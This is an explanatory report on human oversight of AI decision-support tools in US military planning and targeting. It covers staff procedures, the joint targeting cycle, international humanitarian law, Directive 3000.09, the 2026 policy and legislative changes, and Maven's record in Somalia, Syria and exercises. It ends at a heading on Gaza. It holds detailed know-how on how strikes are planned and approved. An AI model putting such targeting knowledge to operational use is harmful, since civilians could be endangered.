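# Human-in-the-loop requirements for AI decision support in military command and targeting

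## What do a commander and staff do, and where can a language model enter?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to gather and present information and suggest options to decision-makers. Armed forces use such systems to plan operations, move supplies and choose targets. Some now include a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on vast amounts of text and answers questions and drafts documents by predicting what text comes next. A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that the system cannot act until a person approves. How much the rule achieves depends on the large amount of desk work that goes into a strike or plan before it reaches that person.

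### Commanders and staffs

A commander decides what a force will try to achieve, chooses the plan and accepts its risk. The staff, the officers and specialists who collect information, prepare plans and write orders, do nearly all the work that leads up to those decisions. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0, Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2015), commanders are responsible for all that their staffs do or fail to do, and they cannot delegate that responsibility. Many people in a headquarters made decisions long before AI was introduced, however, because commanders can delegate authority. Under the manual they are expected to do so, with trained staff members making routine decisions so that the commander can attend to the important ones.

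Staffs divide their work by specialty. An intelligence section studies the enemy, a logistics section tracks fuel and ammunition, and a military lawyer advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement (the command's own limits on when its troops may use force). Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated judgment of how friendly forces, the enemy and civilians affect its specialty.

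Staffs also divide their work by time. In a US Army division, a formation of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, one cell controls the current fight, another prepares the next one, and a plans cell works on later operations. Harrell (2026) notes in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* that some division headquarters are authorized more than 580 people, yet the plans cell has nine posts and the cell for the next fight has five. The planners depend on the rest of the headquarters for their information.

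### From a mission to a written order

The Army's standard planning method is the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. In 2022 the Army moved it from FM 6-0 to a separate planning manual. The U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* announced that manual's release. Harrell still treats the process as the main one for division staffs. Suppose that a division orders one of its brigades to secure a road so that humanitarian aid can travel along it, a sample mission from FM 6-0.

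When a brigade receives a mission, its staff collects the division's order, the maps and the staff's own latest estimates. The commander divides the available time, generally keeping no more than a third for the headquarters' planning and leaving the rest to subordinate units. The headquarters immediately sends those units a first warning order so that they can begin to prepare.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff searches the division's order for specified tasks, which the order states, and implied tasks, which it doesn't state but the mission requires. For example, engineers might have to repair a damaged bridge before any truck can pass, even if the order doesn't mention it. The intelligence section works out what the enemy could do. The commander then approves a short mission statement (who, what, when, where and why) and gives guidance, which may rule out some plans. Before any plan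 exists, the staff also proposes criteria for comparing plans, to remove one source of bias. FM 6-0 ranks mission analysis as the most important step, since no amount of later planning can solve a problem the staff has misunderstood.

In the third step, the staff develops courses of action, which are possible plans for carrying out the mission. Each plan has to be feasible with the time and forces available, worth the resources and risk it involves, and substantially different from the others. In the fourth step, the staff tests each plan in a war game. The operations officer plays the friendly force, and the intelligence officer plays the enemy and tries to win.

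For the fifth step, comparison, many staffs use a weighted matrix. In the manual's sample, planners rank two courses of action on five criteria, giving 1 to the better and 2 to the worse. They double the ranks for maneuver and mass (the concentration of force), which matter more. The first plan does worse on simplicity, maneuver and fires (artillery and air strikes) but better on civil control and mass, so its total is 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 11. The second plan wins with the lower total, 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 10. If the weight on maneuver were one instead of two, both plans would score 9. The manual warns planners against drawing conclusions from arithmetic on subjective weights, and it allows the commander to choose the plan with the worse score.

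That choice is the sixth step. The commander approves one of the plans, changes one or rejects them all, and states how much risk is acceptable. In the seventh step, the staff turns the chosen plan into a written order with annexes and maps.

Harrell estimates that a fully manned plans cell can complete the process in about two days. In practice, observers at the Army's large command exercises typically saw division staffs skip the war game the manual calls for and take a plan straight from the third step into targeting. Kuczynski (2023) draws on similar observations in *Military Decision-Making Process* to argue that staffs do better when they have trained hard in the process beforehand.

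The US Air Force colonel John Boyd gave a much shorter description of military decisions, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which appears throughout the debate on military AI. Observing and orienting build situational awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Most staff labor goes into those two stages. A tool used there can therefore save a headquarters many hours without affecting the decision, but it can also change the decision substantially by changing what the commander sees.

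### The targeting cycle

Targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and pairing each with a suitable response. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a cycle of six phases, which may overlap. The example here is an enemy air-defense network.

1. The commander sets the objective, perhaps safe flight over a certain valley, along with priorities and limits.
2. Analysts study the network as a system of radars, command posts and missile batteries, and look for the parts on which the rest depend. They build a folder on each candidate and check it against the law of war and the rules of engagement.
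3. Specialists calculate which weapon, and how many of it, would produce the wanted effect on a target of that size, shape and hardness. They also estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property.
4. The commander approves, amends or rejects the prioritized target list, and planners assign forces to it.
5. Units plan their missions in detail, confirm that the target is still what and where the folder indicates, and strike.
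6. Analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack, which feeds the next round.

Phase three uses numbers throughout, but where a strike may kill or injure civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow anyone to decide on it "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Deliberate targeting covers targets that the force already knows about and has scheduled or prepared for. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are found, or become urgent, too late for deliberate targeting. The difference is timing, not the kind of target, so a mobile missile launcher may be a deliberate target on Monday and a dynamic one on Tuesday.

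Deliberate air strikes are slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the 72-hour US air tasking cycle, which matches targets to weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and refueling tankers. Even when the cycle works perfectly, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike. One of the two authors saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Dynamic targeting is faster, but only a few aircraft stand ready for it, so neither process works well when a commander suddenly wants several dozen known targets hit within a day or two. The same general standards of care apply to dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that analysts may know less about them when the weapon is released.

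### Language models and the systems around them

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program running it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a large body of writing, and further training steers it toward useful answers. Nothing in the basic procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so the model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact in the same fluent prose as a true one. Developers can reduce the problem by placing relevant documents in the model's input, but the model may still misreport them.

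A chatbot answers one request and waits for the next. An LLM agent is an LLM set up to pursue a goal over many steps, choosing its own queries and tools. The surrounding program reads the model's output, runs any search or calculation it requests, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. An officer might ask a chatbot which bridges on a route can carry a tank, then read the answer. An agent asked to plan the route may query a map server, discard two reports as out of date and choose a crossing before anyone reads any of its output.

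A staff could use an LLM at nearly any point in the planning process, since so much of its work is reading and writing. The LLM could list the tasks in a higher headquarters' order, draft the warning order, propose courses of action, argue the enemy's side in a war game or fill in the comparison matrix. These uses carry very different stakes. An officer can find a missed task by rereading the order, but has no correct answer against which to check a rank of 1 or 2 in the matrix.

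An LLM can be one of several parts of an AI-DSS, but some of these systems don't need one. Under Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's definition, an AI-DSS must perform six functions.

| Function | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Combines many kinds of data into one continuously updated store | Sensor reports, imagery, supply figures and written orders |
| Generate | Draws from the store what a particular user needs | For a supply planner, the units likeliest to run out of ammunition |
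| Enable | Lets users build their own displays and workflows | A watch officer's dashboard for one assigned task |
| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | Sending fire orders to an artillery unit once a person approves |
| Share | Gives other authorized users the parts they may see | Removing classified details before passing on a report |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with existing military systems | Reading the status of guns from the Army's artillery control system |

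These functions rely on different kinds of software, which fail in different ways. An image classifier, which labels objects in pictures, may miss tanks in a desert if it was trained on pictures of European winters, and it can report high confidence when it is wrong. A database fails when it is out of date. For example, an old copy of a target list may still include a building that has since been moved to the no-strike list. Scheduling algorithms, which assign aircraft to targets, fail when the figures for fuel or crews are wrong. The US military was using scheduling software decades before LLMs. In 1991, it used the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to schedule the transport of troops and cargo in the Gulf War.

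People often extend claims about one of these parts to all of them. The staff savings that the US Army reports for the Maven Smart System, the AI-DSS most widely used by US commands for targeting and planning, reflect a combination of software and reorganized work and do not isolate an LLM's contribution. Similarly, an LLM's invented citation is not evidence against a scheduling algorithm. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco distinguish between the parts in their proposals. They would use scheduling algorithms to allocate aircraft, leave the choice of weapons to experienced people, and limit LLMs to narrow jobs such as preparing versions of a document for release to allies.

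### Where the person stands

A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person approves, on the loop if it acts unless a supervisor stops it, and out of the loop if it acts and nobody can approve or stop it. The Patriot and Aegis air defenses, which the United States deployed in the 1980s, have modes that keep a human on the loop. Once operators switch these modes on, the systems engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically, but a supervisor can still halt the firing. US policy on autonomous weapons uses another standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

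Each of these labels applies to a single action, so the same system may have a person in the loop for firing but not for sorting the imagery that led to it. A hypothetical strike request shows how this can happen. It follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's steps for dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

A drone films a district at dusk. An image classifier marks one truck as a mobile rocket launcher, and an analyst looks at the marked frames but not at the hours of unmarked film (find). Other software links the truck to a radio intercept from the same streets and moves it up the queue. The analyst now has two apparently independent signs and confirms the identification and the location (fix). A tracking program predicts that the truck will leave in twelve minutes (track). The system checks the coordinates against the no-strike list and displays the two weapons that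 could arrive in time, along with an estimate of civilian casualties. An LLM condenses eleven intelligence reports into four sentences, and an operations officer and a lawyer review the package on the same screen (target). The commander reads it, asks one question and approves. The system sends the order to an artillery battery (engage), and the drone films the result (assess).

The commander was in the loop, and other people were at two earlier points, but software had determined which truck they looked at, how long they had to think and which sentences of the eleven reports they read. Suppose the truck was a water tanker and the ninth report mentioned water deliveries to that street. The truck would have kept the classifier's wrong label, "launcher", through every later step, and the summary would have left out the one line that contradicted it. The commander's approval would still have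 met the human-in-the-loop requirement.

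## What human role do law and policy require?

Neither international law nor US policy has a general rule that a person must approve every strike. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, instead requires people to make certain assessments before an attack and holds them accountable for those assessments. If the commander in the example had destroyed a water tanker, the commander's approval of the strike would not be a defense. Investigators would ask how the commander and staff had tried to identify the truck.

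### What IHL requires before an attack

Most of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the central rules on attack (distinction, proportionality and precautions) as binding, though it disputes some of the protocol's wording.

Distinction means that forces may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that carries enemy tanks to the front this week could stop being a military objective next month, after the front has moved. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities,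 and nobody may attack a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are.

Someone therefore has to judge what the truck is, what the enemy is using it for now and how much doubt remains. An image classifier can score how closely the truck resembles the launchers in its training data, but the commander can't determine from that score how much doubt is too much.

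Once a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits attacking it if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Software can help predict that harm from analysts' estimates of blast effects, building strength and the number of residents at a given hour. But there is no common unit for comparing the harm with military advantage. Five expected civilian deaths might not be excessive if the target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a crowded town, but would very probably be excessive if the launcher has broken down and has no rockets left. The advantage depends on the battle and the commander's plan, which the casualty software doesn't contain.

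Courts judge these decisions on what the attacker could have known. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. Under that test, a commander isn't guilty merely because a strike turned out badly, but reassuring information on a screen isn't a complete defense either. The staff in the example had the report about water deliveries but read only a summary that left it out, and they would have to defend relying on that summary as a reasonable use of the information they had.

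The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Article 57 of the protocol addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it applies to staff officers as well as the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians in advance if circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive, so someone has to keep watching after the order goes out.

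"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so the law permits less checking in twelve minutes than in a day. But a shortage of time is a weaker excuse when the attacking force caused it by choosing to process more targets than its staff could examine. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that nongovernmental organizations have raised this concern about campaigns run at the pace that AI allows.

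### Must a person make these assessments?

Lawyers disagree about whether IHL requires human decisions or only lawful attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions in promoting the law, holds that people must make the legal judgments. It argues that the treaty places duties on those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that a machine cannot owe a duty or stand trial for breaching one. It also argues that applying terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" requires value judgments about a particular situation, and that a judgment programmed in advance may not fit the circumstances in which the system is used.

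In 2021 the ICRC called for new treaty rules that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest by type of target, place, duration and scale. It also wants people to be able to supervise the permitted weapons and switch them off in time. It holds that decision-support software may inform human judgments but must not replace them. The ICRC doesn't conclude that every use of autonomy is unlawful, and its call for new rules suggests that existing treaties allow some of what it wants to prohibit.

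The opposing view is that IHL regulates what armed forces do but not how they decide to do it. No article of the protocol mentions human control. Navies have laid mines for well over a century, and Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for decades. States have not treated either as unlawful merely because nobody selects each target. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* adopts a version of this view. The manual also places the duties on people, so the weapon itself doesn't have to make legal determinations, and a commander can comply by choosing where, when and against what kind of threat to switch it on.

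The second view is persuasive for a ship far out at sea, where anything approaching at three times the speed of sound is a missile. It is much weaker for an attack in a town, because proportionality depends on a military advantage that changes with the plan. Both views accept that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on particular types of arms, endorsed this principle in 2019.

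The disagreement matters less for an AI-DSS, because a person still decides to attack and, on either view, owes the duties of verification and proportionality. It remains unsettled how much of the assessment the commander may take from software without examining it, and the treaty sets only the general standard of doing everything feasible.

### Directive 3000.09

The US policy that comes closest to specifying the human role is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile,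 engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The requirement for "appropriate" human judgment applies to a weapon's design and testing as well as its use. Designers have to build controls that trained operators readily understand, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon. Testers have to show that it works as expected in realistic conditions, and commanders have to use it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. US diplomats have explained that human judgment is different from manual control, because a commander can exercise judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and then let the weapon select individual targets. They have also described "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since a gun that defends a ship against a salvo of missiles needs a different human role from a drone that hunts vehicles near a village.

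The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before units receive them. Some types are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

Critics object that the main term has no content. Liang wrote in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that the requirement "has lacked a clear definition". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons", the category the requirement covers, means, but proposes updating the existing definitions rather than starting again. The official defense of flexibility is reasonable up to a point, since any fixed number of seconds or approvals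 would be wrong for most weapons. But a commander still cannot tell from the directive how long to look at a target or what evidence to ask for.

For planning staffs, the directive's larger gap is its scope. The Pentagon wrote it to prevent unintended engagements by weapons that fire without human intervention. An AI-DSS isn't a weapon, and a person decides whether to fire after seeing its output. In the truck example, an artillery crew fired on a commander's order. The directive would not have applied to the classifier, the software that matched the radio intercept or the LLM that condensed the reports, although each contributed to the mistake. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do apply to such tools and call on personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care, but they don't include the directive's approval procedure.

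Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that extending the directive to planning would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). He reasons that planners have moved from asking software how to destroy a given target to asking it which targets to attack and what to attack them with. In a conventional planning group, many specialists check one another's work. Software may take the same factors into account, but it is nearly impossible to see how it weighed them.

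### The policy changes of 2026

A directive is department policy, which the department's leaders can rewrite. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reads the order as a sign that the Pentagon would also reassess its earlier restraints. No US statute prohibits fully autonomous weapons, so under the permissive view of IHL they can be a lawful use. A vendor that wants a person to decide on each attack therefore cannot rely on the word "lawful" to guarantee that.

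That was one of the two points in dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In February and March, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier's terms of use, should set the limits on military operations. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems, and signed a contract with OpenAI.

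Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, and the preliminary rulings differed. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The litigation concerns the government's powers over its suppliers and whether it punished Anthropic for its views, so even a final ruling is unlikely to define how much human judgment a strike requires.

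The dispute also had little to do with decision support. Anthropic's exclusions did not cover a staff using a model to help plan an operation and then making the decisions itself. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Just Security, US forces had used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

On June 5, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 revision was still the latest version when Liang described the order in the July/August issue of *Arms Control Today*. The rewrite could extend the directive to planning software or loosen the standard for weapons. Partly because of unease about the administration's revisions, senators wanted to put the human role into a statute, which a secretary of defense cannot change alone.

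### What Congress proposed

Congress sets defense policy each year in a National Defense Authorization Act. In May and June 2026, while the use of AI in the air campaign against Iran was in the news, senators introduced six bills on military AI that they hoped to include in the act. Just Security found wide agreement among the bills on human control, operator training, testing, monitoring and a few outright bans. The bills differ in how precisely they describe the human role.

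Senator Adam Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and would require operators to assess whether a system's outputs comply with the law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require commanders or operators to understand the operational context in which a weapon is used, and would require the department to keep records of targeting decisions. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill consists mainly of prohibitions. The secretary of defense could waive its prohibition on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances, but only if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators, a rare measurable standard in this debate. Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton also proposed a study of how AI affects the skills of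 the people meant to supervise it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee took most of its text from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and added large parts of Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, present Kelly's provision as a way to keep authority over lethal force with people. According to Liang, the committee's text also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

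Section 1647 of the Senate draft covers military AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds and defines a second, "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Under this definition, commanders or operators must be able to supervise, intervene in or terminate the use of force, ensure that it complies with US and international law, and understand the operational context. A person on the loop could satisfy the definition, because it requires the ability to stop an attack but not prior approval. However, reviewers would place each system in one of two risk tiers with a corresponding level of human judgment, and the Pentagon could require prior approval of attacks for the riskier tier.

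The Senate draft also sets more concrete duties. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Personnel would train in questioning, overriding and disengaging a system's outputs. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Section 1653 adds that the use of force must stay under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

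The House text instead directs the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies, and leaves most of the content to the department. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, covers AI systems "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Its examples are planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations. By July the provision had become section 1524 of the House bill.

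This scope is much broader than the directive's. It would cover most of the software in the truck example, including the LLM, because a summary that a commander reads before a strike supports the decision to strike. The word "intended" might limit the scope, since a general-purpose chatbot that an officer happens to use for the same summary may not be intended for that purpose. The Pentagon would have to settle this in its new policy.

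The May draft would require categories for the systems it covers, based on mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences. Each category would have its own rules for approval, testing, training, operator intervention and audit. The Pentagon would have a year to write these rules, and ongoing operations could continue in the meantime. The draft also pushes for speed. Another section sets a goal of making new AI models available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, and the updated policy would need procedures for rapid fielding after software changes. A staff might then receive a different model every few months, when its officers had learned where the tool fails from using the previous one.

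A separate House provision would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including events that could have caused significant harm but did not. For certain incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a correction plan and confirm that the fix was in place before operational use continued.

As rules for decision support, the two drafts thus have complementary weaknesses. The House text covers planning as well as targeting but lets the Pentagon decide what people must do, while the Senate text spells out the duties but concentrates on weapons and targeting. Just Security criticizes all the proposals for not specifying how much time, information and independence a person needs for their involvement to be meaningful. An officer could approve the final recommendation without examining the data and intermediate steps behind it, and whether such an approval protects anyone would depend on how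 the drafts are applied.

Opinions differ on how strict the rules should be. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for robust safeguards in the act. Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. The House approach addresses Bender's worry better because the Pentagon can revise a policy faster than Congress can amend a law. That also makes it a weaker protection if the Pentagon wants fewer restraints.

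### The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the exception to this flexibility. The Senate draft prohibits the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" and has no provision for a waiver. Members of both parties had sought such a law since 2023, and it would put already declared policy into statute. In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France each committed to human control over the actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons.

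The Senate wording is narrower than that commitment because it covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee left that out. Under the Senate text, an AI-DSS could therefore still help select nuclear targets, just as it could select the truck.

### The state of the final bill

None of these provisions was law in early December 2026. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the bill it had reported on June 16 and the one the House had passed on July 22. The text also appears, under the same date, as a new House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. The duties described above come from the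 summer drafts. Negotiators often merge or drop provisions at this stage, so the drafts are a reliable guide to what each chamber wanted but not to the wording that will bind the Pentagon.

### Allied policies

The United Kingdom uses a formula close to the American one. Its 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon live or set limits on it before it is used. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, applies to AI across the whole of defense, including planning tools as well as weapons. It requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The directive already has, in outline, the wider scope that the House wants for the Pentagon.

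NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to six principles, including lawfulness, traceability and human responsibility. It calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is nearly the same as the Pentagon's wording and no easier to apply. The principles cover all military AI, but each member remains responsible for how its forces carry them out.

Australia has put less weight on any single decision. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that runs from legal review and design through testing, training and rules of engagement to the targeting process and the review of each operation. This approach is useful for decision support because it directs attention to the stages where errors enter. But when control is spread over so many stages, each official can assume that the important check took place at another one.

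Like the American approach, all three approaches vary the human role with the context. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and Britain and Australia endorsed, goes a little further on what people need to know. The declaration, which isn't legally binding, calls for users to have enough training to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking.

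The duties that matter most to a US headquarters are these:

| Source and status | Who must decide | With what information | What must be recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHL, binding | The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack | Whatever they can feasibly obtain to verify the target and to weigh civilian harm against military advantage | No general log of each decision, though commanders must report breaches of the law |
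| Directive 3000.09 (2023), Pentagon policy for weapons | Commanders and operators, at "appropriate levels" of judgment | Training, tested performance and controls they can readily understand | Auditable documents on a system's design and data |
| Senate draft, not law | Commanders or operators who can supervise, intervene or stop the attack, within a human chain of command | The operational context and adequate monitoring data | The data and logic behind target selection, plus failures and near misses |
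| House draft, not law | For the Pentagon to set for each category of system | For the Pentagon to set, with training in proportion to the risk | Enough for audit and tracing, plus AI incidents |

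## What has happened when AI supported targeting in war?

The US military has used AI to find targets since 2017, and the Israeli military since at least 2021. In nearly every publicized case, a person approved the attack, or the military involved maintains that one did. The first tools labeled objects in drone video, and later ones scored people or buildings as possible targets. LLMs are so new that the wartime record contains little about them.

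### Maven in Somalia and Syria, 2017 to 2019

Project Maven began as a way to relieve tired analysts. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes sixteen-hour days spent watching drone video for small anomalies. Maven used image classifiers, not LLMs, to search the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

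The Maven software reached US forces in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. Shabibi (2026) presents the study in *Maven's dawn*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

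| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The difference in the last row of the table could easily be chance because the numbers are small, at about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of 153 (one in five).

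The rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors. In 2019, US Africa Command attributed the pace of strikes to Somali partner forces, which it said had become more capable and were developing more targets (*AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019). The command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, so the pace was already high before Maven could have had much effect.

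Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and adds that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir, the data-analysis company behind the current Maven software, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. The study is weak evidence that Maven made strikes more harmful, but better evidence against the claim that early AI made them safer, for which Shabibi found no support. Maven may still have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

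Manson's book links one attack from this period directly to Maven. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance aircraft watched the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

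Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people had to judge who was in it and why it was there. The public accounts don't show what else the commander knew. Even simple detection was unreliable at this stage. Manson reports that the first models were less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia.

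### From one Army corps to every combatant command

In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began a series of exercises with what became the Maven Smart System. Palantir developed the system after Google left the Maven program in 2018 following protests over Google's involvement in AI targeting. The system shows drone feeds, satellite images, radar tracks, written reports and the output of image classifiers on one screen, and staff can use it to take a target from detection through to the choice of a weapon. In an early exercise, software identified a tank in satellite imagery, people confirmed the identification, and a rocket artillery crew fired on the tank.

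Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven's image recognition had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria on February 2, 2024. Central Command runs American operations in the Middle East, and US forces hit more than 85 targets that day. Moore said that people checked the software's suggestions at each step. The command had also tried a tool that recommended an order of attack and a weapon for each target, but the tool often did worse than people.

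By Stanley's count, the Maven Smart System had more than 50,000 users by May 2026. It had spread to all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or a field such as transport. The Pentagon is making it a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

The best-known claim about Maven's value is that a targeting cell of about 20 people using it could match the output of the cell that served the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, attributes this judgment to the 18th Airborne Corps, which considered the 2003 cell the most efficient in US history.

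The comparison counts the people in the cell and how fast they process targets, but leaves out the people elsewhere who make that pace possible, such as the engineers who maintain the software, the contractors who label training images and the intelligence agencies that supply the data. It also sets a result obtained largely in exercises beside one from a real war, and attributes two decades of progress in satellites, networks and databases to a single product.

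The comparison also does not measure whether the targets were right. The corps' stated goal was to make 1,000 decisions an hour to accept or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared those equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps' soldiers correctly identified a tank about 84 percent of the time and Maven's algorithms about 60 percent, falling below 30 percent in snow. A staff saving of this general kind is believable, because much of the old work was moving information by hand between incompatible systems. But the smaller cell also has far fewer people who might know that a building has changed use.

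### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

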